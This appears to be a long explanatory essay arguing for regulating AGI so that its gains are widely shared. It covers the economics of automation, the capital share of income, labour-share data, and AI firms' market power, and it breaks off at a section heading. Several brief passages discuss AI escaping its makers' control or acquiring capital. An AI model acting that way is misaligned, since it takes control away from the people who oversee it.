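# The case for regulating artificial general intelligence so that it benefits everyone over the long term

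## What the argument says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as skilled people. Some authors also include physical work done through robots. Nobody has built such a system yet, but several very rich companies are trying. Many people, including the heads of some of those companies, think AGI needs governing. They fear that without rules, markets and rivalry would let AGI enrich and empower a few, disrupt everyone else's lives, and set the course of the far future without most people having a say. Others think binding rules are unnecessary, premature, or more dangerous than AGI itself.

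Definitions of AGI vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), the AI risk researchers Sotala and Yampolskiy required human-level performance across a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a weakly defined term" in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025) and used it to mean systems that can work at human level on increasingly complex problems "in many fields". Today's systems arguably meet Altman's definition, but they don't meet the charter's.

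Superintelligence is the step beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Regulation means binding rules that public authorities make and enforce. Governance is broader and also includes taxes, public ownership, company charters and voluntary pledges.

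As of December 2026, AI systems are partway to artificial general intelligence and improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on largely software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the human professional on 41.3 per cent of the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real paid freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5 per cent.

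### The argument

Stripped down, it has four premises.

1. AGI would be extremely valuable, as a source of wealth and as a source of power.
2. By default, most of the gains and most of the control would go to a small number of people.
3. That would harm most people, and it might be impossible to reverse.
4. Public rules can change the outcome at an acceptable cost.

Therefore governments should make such rules, and the risk of irreversibility is a reason to make them early.

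Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each premise has critics, several of whom appear in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Gordon Moore and Steven Pinker thought AGI was remote, which would leave nothing to regulate for now. The economist Robin Hanson expected an economy that might double in months, but he saw this mainly as a transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubted that it posed a major risk. The legal scholar John McGinnis wanted the government to fund research into safe AGI and leave AGI development unregulated. Altman himself has given a reason to doubt that the gains would stay with a few. He suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, which spread into nearly everything while hardly anyone thought about transistor companies.

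Sotala and Yampolskiy defended taking AGI seriously by comparing it to asteroid impacts. If an impact that threatens civilisation happens once in a hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next hundred years is about 0.1 per cent, yet people still think the subject worth studying. The comparison supports studying AGI, but binding rules impose greater burdens than research does, and the comparison can't show that any particular rule would do enough good to justify them.

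Glenn (2026), a futurist who chairs a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, recently made nearly the whole argument. He warned that AGI in the hands of a few nations, corporations or elite groups "could entrench economic dominance" and that its impact may be irreversible. He wanted national licensing systems and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. But much of the urgency in his essay comes from a different fear, that AGI will escape everybody's control. People often conflate the two fears, but it matters that either could come true without the other.

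### Why alignment does not answer it

The fear of losing control is the fear that alignment will fail. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, gave an early version of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people can't step in quickly, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

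Suppose engineers solve this completely, so that the factory makes exactly the bottles its owner wants and stops when he wants it to. Nobody else has gained any claim on the bottles or any say over what the factory does next. An obedient system serves whoever commands it, and the more capable it is, the more that person can do without anyone's cooperation.

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would run the state by calculating how populations behave. Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He thought the machine was far too crude to take over by itself, but he feared that some group of people would use it "to increase their control over the rest of the human race".

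One can object that this notion of alignment is too narrow. Sotala and Yampolskiy used "safe AGI" to mean systems that respect values nearly all humans share, and such a system would refuse the worst orders no matter who gave them. That would help a good deal. But while nearly everyone opposes exterminating people or forcibly reprogramming their brains, there is far less agreement about who should own the shares or how much tax the owners should pay. Somebody also has to decide to build the refusals in and to leave them in, so the question of who controls the system remains.

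Sharing AGI's benefits in turn depends on alignment, because a tax on AI profits is no use if nobody can control the AI. The argument for sharing therefore assumes that alignment goes reasonably well, and it would still apply if alignment went perfectly.

### What "benefits everyone" could mean

The argument draws on at least three worries: how wealth and influence are distributed, whether social order holds while everything changes, and where civilisation ends up in the long run. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) discussed all three in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. On distribution, they noted that wages have always been spread more evenly than income from capital, so machines that replace workers would tend to widen inequality, and that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. On order, they pointed out that norms and institutions take years or decades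 to build, and that legislators in a hurry write bad laws. Over the long run, they thought competition without global coordination could push everyone toward outcomes nobody chose. They presented these as risks rather than predictions, claiming, for instance, only that extreme inequality is more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times.

A remedy for one of these worries can make another worse. Bostrom and colleagues wanted the world to have drastic measures available to prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination, such as intensive global surveillance or a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. Such measures would involve an extreme concentration of power, so someone who came to the argument worried about concentrated power might reasonably find them worse than the failure they are meant to prevent.

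"Benefits" is ambiguous as well. On the modest standard, everyone gains something. On the demanding one, everyone also keeps a say.

A fairness argument supports the modest standard. If building superintelligence carries some risk of killing everyone, then everyone bears that risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she shares the risk, fairness gives her a claim to part of the proceeds. Honouring such claims might also be cheap relative to world output. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion, which would be 5 per cent of world output if output reached roughly $6 quadrillion. That is some 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one measures prices, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century,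 so six doublings at that pace would take about two hundred years. Hanson has argued that human-level machine intelligence could bring a doubling every year, or even every month.

None of this gives anyone a vote. Bostrom and colleagues argued for the demanding standard using a choice between two options. Most people would rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. Both options give the same expected amount of power, so the preference suggests that extra power, like extra money, is worth less to a typical person the more they already have. People who don't yet know who will control AGI therefore have a selfish reason to want control spread widely.

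The modest standard may also be unstable without the demanding one. Hanson has suggested that humans could live among AGIs much as pensioners live now, keeping their property after they stop producing anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that if humans had negligible power, the AGIs might have no reason to keep them around. Their reply was about AGIs, but people who depended on a few human owners of AGIs would be in a similar position.

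### Why economists accept regulation at all

Economists have standard reasons for public rules, which apply to much more than AI. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a deal, like the risk to the girl in Azerbaijan, so the parties have little reason to consider it. Market power lets a firm charge more or offer less because its customers have nowhere else to go. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) thought AI might tend toward a "natural global oligopoly", partly because serving one more customer costs so little, but they added that economists are far from agreeing on this. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that sellers can't easily withhold from people who don't pay. Published safety research is an example, and markets supply too little of it.

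That list doesn't include inequality. Even in a market with none of these failures, most income can go to a few people. Whether that is bad is a moral question, and the textbook remedy is taxes and transfers, which leave firms free to build what they like. So on the standard account, the case for regulating AGI, in the strict sense of regulation, rests more on risk and monopoly than on unequal income. Even when a market fails, a given rule may not improve matters. Bostrom and colleagues granted that charging innovators for the harm they do to outsiders, without crediting them for the benefits, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both.

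### From Wiener to Altman

Wiener worked out the economic half of the argument first. In "The Machine Age", a 1949 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he expected new machines to cut the value of the routine factory worker until that worker was "not worth hiring at any price". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and said that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the economic conditions of slaves. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He distrusted industrialists, who in his experience told the government to keep out of a new industry, took all the profit they could, and then left the public to deal with the damage. He guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established. No such depression followed in that time, which sceptics of the present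 argument can fairly point out.

For decades after that, writing about very advanced AI focused mostly on machines that misbehave. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which first circulated in 2013, is a good example. It notes that automation could move wealth and power to the owners of AGI, and cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal to support humans through taxation once robots outcompete them. But the survey is mainly about AGI that causes harm against its owners' wishes.

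The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the question of ownership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its common good principle, as the Future of Life Institute paraphrased it, is that people should create superintelligence for the common good of all humanity. The following year, Stephen Hawking discussed distribution while answering questions from Reddit users. If machines produce everything, he said, everyone can live in luxury, or most people can end up miserably poor because the machines' owners have successfully lobbied against redistribution.

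In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI. One is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the verbs "benefit" and "empower" cover both standards. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to this principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene read it as an advance message to whoever gets AGI first: "It's not yours." The philosopher Patrick Lin was uneasy. He said that counting beneficiaries is one of several approaches to ethics, and that it can justify severe harm to a small group if enough other people gain. A law based on the principle would have to add rights that gains to other people can't override.

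Industrialists later took up the argument, which had begun with a professor's distrust of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter pledged that AGI would benefit all of humanity and that the company would avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The company also capped its investors' profits for a time. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", and that this might call for early intervention, perhaps a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was saying capitalism had depended on some balance between the two. A month later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set universal prosperity and democratic control over key decisions as separate goals. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the shift as less about AGI and more about the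 question of power.

### The charge of hype

Some people are suspicious of talk about AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) described it as "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation that are set too far in the future to check but attract attention and investment in the meantime. Belsunces Gonçalves also argued that such talk presents private firms as the stewards of humanity's future and makes democratic oversight look obsolete. Tangermann, in *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits*, wrote more bluntly that Altman was "selling dreams" while his company tried to raise another $40 billion. The definition of AGI can also have financial consequences. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman said that his use of the word AGI did not alter the definitions governing OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

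The critique makes a technical claim and a political one. Tangermann called AGI "a distant pipe dream" and Belsunces Gonçalves thought it was not technically feasible. The technical claim is much harder to maintain after a year in which the best score on real freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. The political claim is that talk of AGI already moves capital and authority toward a handful of firms. If so, power is concentrating whether or not AGI ever arrives, and the sceptics have given their own reason for oversight.

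A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the argument is sound, and Wiener had no AI company to finance when he made it in 1949. Suspicion about motives is more relevant to the proposed remedies, because a company that warns about concentrated power and then offers cheaper AI as the answer, as Altman did in 2025, is recommending its own product.

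## How automation could move income from workers to owners

Most people get most of their income from work. If machines take over that work, the money now paid in wages will probably go to the machines' owners. This is the simplest reason to expect AGI to enrich a few people. In June 2026 Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that David Ricardo had the same worry during the Industrial Revolution. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but their products became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and supplying those things created new jobs. Imas said that employment among people of prime working age is now close to a record high.

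So the argument needs a reason why AGI would break the pattern. The best candidate is a change in the elasticity of substitution.

### How an economy divides its income

National income consists of the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets such as machines, buildings and companies. In rich countries, the capital share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

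The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, it's about 0.5.

Economists often model this with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A·(a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

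Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The number a sets how much weight capital has, and r equals 1 − 1/elasticity. If firms compete, so that they pay each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, the capital share is

a·k^r / (a·k^r + 1 − a)

where k is capital per worker. Choose units so that k starts at 1, and the capital share starts at a. Now set a = 0.4 and let k grow tenfold while technology stays the same.

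| Elasticity | Capital share, starting at 40% | Average wage, compared with the start | Return on each unit of capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.4 times | 2% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.9 times | 59% |

Adding capital raises the capital share only if the elasticity is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the capital share is 0.04/0.64, or about 6 per cent. The owners have ten times as much capital as before but together earn about a quarter of what they used to, because the return on each unit has collapsed. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the share is about 1.26/1.86, or 68 per cent. The return still falls, but the owners' extra capital more than makes up for it.

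### Piketty's spiral

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock resets it. The rich save a larger part of their income than the poor do. They also earn higher returns, since they can hire better managers and make investments that aren't open to people with less money. Piketty pointed to American university endowments, where the biggest funds earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

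That explains why ownership of capital might become more concentrated. For incomes to become ever more unequal as a result, capital also has to keep earning a large part of all income while it piles up, and this requires an elasticity above one. (Two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but carrots are such a small part of the economy that this hardly affects inequality.)

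The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has probably been below one. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the AI research organisation Epoch, wrote the paper with Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Imas. The paper also gives three other pieces of evidence. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that a shortage of labour limits production. And if capital could expand output without more workers, better technology would have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

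One analogy compares owners of capital to the few people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well gets richer. But if all the owners dig until water is plentiful, its price falls so far that together they earn less than before, and the gains go to everyone who drinks. Capital has worked much the same way, because adding tools without adding workers brings smaller and smaller returns, as when someone with two hands is given a third hammer.

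Trammell and Patel think full automation would end this. By full automation they mean that machines could make every good or service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, but production wouldn't need them. Robots could then build more robots without running short of workers, and each new robot would still be useful. In the formula, the elasticity rises above one and k grows without limit, so the capital share approaches 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when this would happen.

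The distribution of income then depends on who owns which assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, which is not ordinarily used to make chips or robots. The wealthiest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure might settle at around 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

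Wealth inequality would hold steady only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes earning 10 per cent a year, and one reinvests all of the income while the other reinvests half. After fifty years the first is about ten times as rich as the second. In today's economy, heavy saving by the rich pushes returns down and wages up, which limits the gap. Full automation would remove that correction, and whoever saved most persistently would end up with nearly all the wealth.

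Private markets widen the gap. Companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when ownership is mostly limited to founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms now hold 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to companies whose value lies in proprietary technology, which small investors can't assess. At present, new founders displace some of the old fortunes, but if AI systems found the companies, the profits will go to whoever already owns those systems.

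Inheritance would also matter more. A young person with no assets can currently earn a wage and save some of it. Poor countries have been able to advance in a similar way. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that makes their underused workers more productive. Neither approach would work once labour stopped being scarce. A family that spent its fortune could rarely earn it back, so rich families would have good reason to put their money into trusts that keep heirs from spending it all. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

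### Whether the capital share would reach 100 per cent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and that capital's share of income will rise. He objects to the inference that this share will reach 100 per cent. In his view, that would require machines to be perfect replacements for people in every task in the economy, or capital to grow forever.

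Capital keeps growing only if each additional machine earns more than savers require. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for putting off spending, plus enough to cover wear and obsolescence. Cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because something better comes out, so the required return could be around 33 per cent. If the return ever drops below that, people stop accumulating capital and its share of income levels off, perhaps at 60 or 70 per cent.

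The worked example shows why this is hard to settle by reasoning alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls toward zero as capital grows, so accumulation eventually stops. At an elasticity of 2, the return never drops below 40 per cent of its starting value, so accumulation stops only if that floor is below the hurdle. Nobody knows what the floor or the hurdle would be in an economy with AGI.

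Obsolescence probably slows the accumulation of capital less than Albrecht suggests. A chip loses its value because a better one costs about the same, so a given amount of saving buys more computing every year. Albrecht does count cheaper machines among the forces that favour accumulation. Scarce land or energy would limit accumulation more, but if land runs short, the income goes to landowners, not back to workers.

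Both sides accept the measured elasticities, so the measurements don't settle the dispute. They come from an economy whose machines needed people to run them, and Trammell and Patel claim that this will change. The estimates do show that the change has to be large. If the elasticity of substitution rose only from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, Piketty's spiral would still not occur.

Even in Albrecht's middle case, where the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 30, most income would go to owners. But unlike in the extreme case, most people would still have a wage, and governments could tax it, subsidise it or train people to earn more.

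In *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, the blogger betterthanrandom complained that Trammell and Patel neglect the transition in another way. Unless the robots arrived overnight, the blogger argued, people would see their position getting worse and vote or revolt for redistribution long before the transition was over. That may be right, but it's a prediction that public rules will correct the market, so it can't be a reason to think the market needs no correction.

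### Who would own the machines

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, thought the scenario was inconsistent. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he found it odd that AI would become so capable and yet stay under human control and under property law as people understood it in 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz listed the assumptions that Trammell and Patel had left unstated: humans survive and keep most of the capital, they invest sensibly in a world they no longer understand, and private property stays secure on any scale, up to people owning galaxies.

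Mowshowitz wrote that the conclusion is "basic math" once those assumptions are added, but he doesn't believe them. He argues that AI systems will be the best investors and will end up with the capital if the law lets them own things, and that they will find it hard to do business at all if the law forbids it.

Some of this is the fear of losing control of AI, which is a different problem from who owns an AI that obeys. But even if every machine obeys, ownership lasts only as long as somebody enforces it, and a government could change the rules to share the machines out or give them to its friends. That is a good reason to distrust any forecast about who will own the galaxies, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast for the first twenty years, which only requires existing shares to remain valid for a while after wages start falling behind.

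Thompson also questioned whether this shift in income would matter. He argued that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it's hard to see why anyone should care who owns the robots. He thought the worry was really envy, since people judge their lives by comparison with others. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and let other people have the galaxies, and he cited a meta-analysis finding that economic inequality doesn't equate to poor mental health or well-being.

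But even when goods are abundant and very cheap, someone with no wage, no shares and no claim on anyone can't buy them. Mowshowitz, who generally likes free markets, concluded that such people would live on public or private charity, or die. He added that supporting them would cost very little compared with that world's total wealth. So Thompson's objection works against people who mind inequality in itself, but it assumes there is already a way to get the goods to everyone else.

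### Work that people value because a person does it

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that human labour will keep a substantial part of the economy even if machines can make everything, because customers sometimes pay for human involvement, which no machine can supply. His example is Starbucks, which could automate most of what its baristas do. The company tried running its shops with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in jobs like these.

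Imas expects the sector to grow because people buy different kinds of things as they get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, though Americans eat more. As food got cheaper, people could only eat so much, so they spent the rest of their money on factory goods and then on services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attributed more than 75 per cent of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Today the richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much higher for categories such as restaurants, entertainment and education.

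Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints, some of which had AI involvement. When a print was the only copy rather than one of many, a human-made print gained 44 per cent in value and an AI-generated one gained 21 per cent. So people seem to care where a thing comes from. But the experiment measured what exclusivity adds to the price of a picture, which is weak evidence about the wages of 50 million people. Imas would probably agree, since he told Patel that nobody has data on how much customers would pay to keep a human in each kind of job.

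Trammell worked out how strong the argument could be in principle. In the research group Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagined people whose satisfaction is

10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work they enjoy. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and humans at most one, so these people aren't especially fond of human work. Hold L at 1, and let prices reflect what the last unit of each is worth to the buyer. When K is 1, human work gets 9 per cent of spending. When K is 5 it gets 52 per cent, and when K is 10 it gets 99 per cent. People have had their fill of machine-made goods, and they spend nearly all their money on each other.

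After making the case, Trammell argued that it won't hold in the real world. He wrote that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned the same way: people will get tired of more horses, cheese and yurts, but a song will always need a singer, so eventually everyone will spend their whole income on songs. A thousand years later, the share of income that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people kept inventing new things to want. Superintelligent machines would presumably be very good at inventing more. Trammell also cited work by the economist Joachim Hubmer on the United States. Richer Americans do spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, as Imas says, but the labour share still fell as the country got richer, because new technologies kept creating uses for capital.

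People's limited time also limits demand for human services. Going to a play takes an evening that could be spent on something else, and if the alternatives get good enough, people won't want to see the play even for free. Similarly, most people wouldn't go back to travelling by slow, bumpy horse even if the ride cost nothing.

Patel raised a more basic problem in the interview. People who sell services to each other will spend some of their earnings on machine-made goods, but machines don't buy coffee from human baristas, so that money leaves the human economy for good. He then noticed a gap in this reasoning. The world has at least a trillion times as many transistors as it once had, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been shrinking, because the value of each transistor fell even faster than their number grew. Robots could likewise become very numerous without a very large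 share of income going to them.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong example. AI might do nearly all of a doctor's work, but patients might still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. He says the labour share may well shrink, but not to zero. Trammell expects human services to slow the decline without stopping it, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Trammell adds that, on either view, a labour share kept up by a few star performers would do nothing for the typical worker.

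### Falling shares and falling wages

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls sharply. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from 60 to 32 per cent, but the average wage nearly doubles because output grows faster than the share shrinks. Trammell thinks the most straightforward models of AGI have the same result. He notes that Italians earn a small share of the world's income, but more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

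The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed*, which Fortune (2026) reported on. He argued that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages are higher after AGI than before, although "labor's relative role shrinks". In his model, a skill is worth the computing power needed to replicate it. Computing power may have more important uses, such as mastering fusion energy or defending the planet against asteroids, which would leave much ordinary work to people. According to betterthanrandom's summary, the blogger Noah Smith also expects limits on energy and computing to leave jobs for humans, including jobs that AI could do better.

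The argument is weakest in its assumption about scarcity. If a skill is worth what it costs to copy, its value can drop as copying gets cheaper, even below what a person needs to live on. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked why anyone would hire him if a model did everything he does, better and faster, "for less than it costs me to eat". Economists usually answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. That principle guarantees that there is something worth trading, but not that workers will earn a living wage. Trammell himself allows that wages could fall to zero, for instance if machine-made alternatives get so good that nobody would spend time on human ones.

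Averages also hide what happens to particular people. Companies took from 1920 to 1940 to automate the work of American telephone operators, even though the technology already existed. According to a study that Imas described to Patel, the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay and mostly below their abilities. Imas thinks such slow displacement could be one of the worst outcomes, because governments respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment but may hardly notice a gradual decline in pay.

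AI could also take jobs without making the economy much richer. If an AI programmer costs only slightly less than a human one, the human loses a salary, the employer saves a little, and there is hardly any new wealth to compensate anyone with. Trammell thinks this is possible but would require a narrow coincidence. Technology good enough to replace many workers would probably also make total output grow fast.

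### The evidence so far

The US labour share was 53.0 per cent of output in nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It fell by 1.6 per cent, or a little under one percentage point, over the year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the figure was 49.6 per cent. Workers look set to get less than half of US income over 2026 as a whole, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

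AI did not cause most of the fall in US workers' share of income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the nonfarm business figure from a peak of 66.2 per cent in 1960 to a range of mostly 54 to 57 per cent since 2010, so at least nine of the roughly thirteen points were lost before anyone was using ChatGPT. Some economists doubt that the share has fallen at all. Imas mentioned a paper by Atkinson that found no decline when the accounting rules are kept constant. AI could still be responsible for some of the recent drop, but its effect can't be isolated from these totals alone, because many other things affect profits and pay.

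The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, was 1.0 per cent higher than a year earlier, while output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher. American workers are on average getting slightly richer but receiving a smaller share of what they produce, much as in the worked example with a high elasticity. However, a year of data can't show that the elasticity has changed.

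There is little sign yet of AI putting large numbers of people out of work. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reviewed the research in July in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). He found little evidence of job losses across the whole economy, citing one study based on corporate executives and another on firms' job postings. Both studies date from March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the models that firms have adopted since. He saw some evidence, from Anthropic's economists, that AI has made it harder for young people to get into certain occupations. By November he was slightly more worried. He said there had been "relatively little displacement", and even some added jobs, but that AI might already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

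Some evidence suggests that AI could reduce inequality among workers. In one experiment that Barr described, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first without AI and then with it. AI cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most. If that carries over to ordinary jobs, AI could give people skills that once took years of training or an expensive education. So far, though, workers who already have that education are more likely to use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with a high school education or less.

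Closing the gap in performance might not raise anyone's pay, either. David Autor and Neil Thompson found that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job it removes. Accounting software took over the simple tasks of bookkeeping clerks, leaving fewer clerks, who were more specialised and better paid. Inventory systems took over the difficult part of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and more were hired, but wages fell.

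## How a few AI companies could gain market power and political influence

The usual argument for regulation assumes that a few companies will come to dominate AI, spend some of their profits on political influence, and use that influence to protect their profits. The economist Luigi Zingales has described this loop for large companies in general. As Akimitsu (2026) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a company that dominates its market can afford to seek political power and has good reason to want it. This scenario is narrower than automation raising the owners' share of income, which could happen without any particular owner gaining much power.

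### Why frontier AI favours big companies

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, pay for a training run before they earn anything from it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts the cost of such a run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. In its scenarios, the cost reaches $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Serving one more customer is cheap by comparison. A $1.5 billion run costs $150 per customer for a company with 10 million customers, and $15 per customer for one with 100 million. The company with the most customers can therefore undercut its competitors and still recover the cost of training.

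The 2030 figures depend heavily on how fast the computation used in frontier training runs grows. The scenario assumes growth of about 2.5 times a year, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth since 2010 at about 4.5 times a year. Over four years, the lower rate multiplies computation by 39 and the higher one by 410.

Large companies also benefit from having more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which a better product attracts more users, whose data help the company improve the product again. It's not clear how strong this loop is for chatbots. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023, but rivals closed most of the technical gap within about a year.

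A company can also gain by operating at several levels of the industry. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a supplier that sells access to its AI model and also sells its own applications. Such a supplier can hurt a rival application without charging it more, for instance by giving it slower service. The tactic works less well if the rival can easily switch to another model. In April 2026, the three major suppliers to businesses were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

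People who expect AGI worry most about AI that speeds up its makers' own research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the two totals are similar, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Suppose two companies are six months apart and the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader will be ahead by five years of research at the old pace. The gap could be smaller, because the need for chips and time to run experiments may keep research from going ten times faster, and because followers can learn a lot from whatever the leader releases.

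### What the companies are worth and who owns them

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on money in politics. Two years earlier, OpenAI was worth $157 billion. The whole American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025, though by some measures it has already passed $100 billion this year. These valuations make sense only if the market becomes far bigger or the companies can eventually charge well above cost.

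Ownership is narrow, but it extends beyond a few founders. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit foundation would hold about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Later investment may have changed those figures. Millions of people own Microsoft shares through pensions and index funds. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list on a stock exchange, which will let small investors buy shares.

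One person can control a company while owning only a small part of it. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Giving everyone a few ordinary shares in such a company would give them part of the profits but no control over its decisions.

### Competition so far

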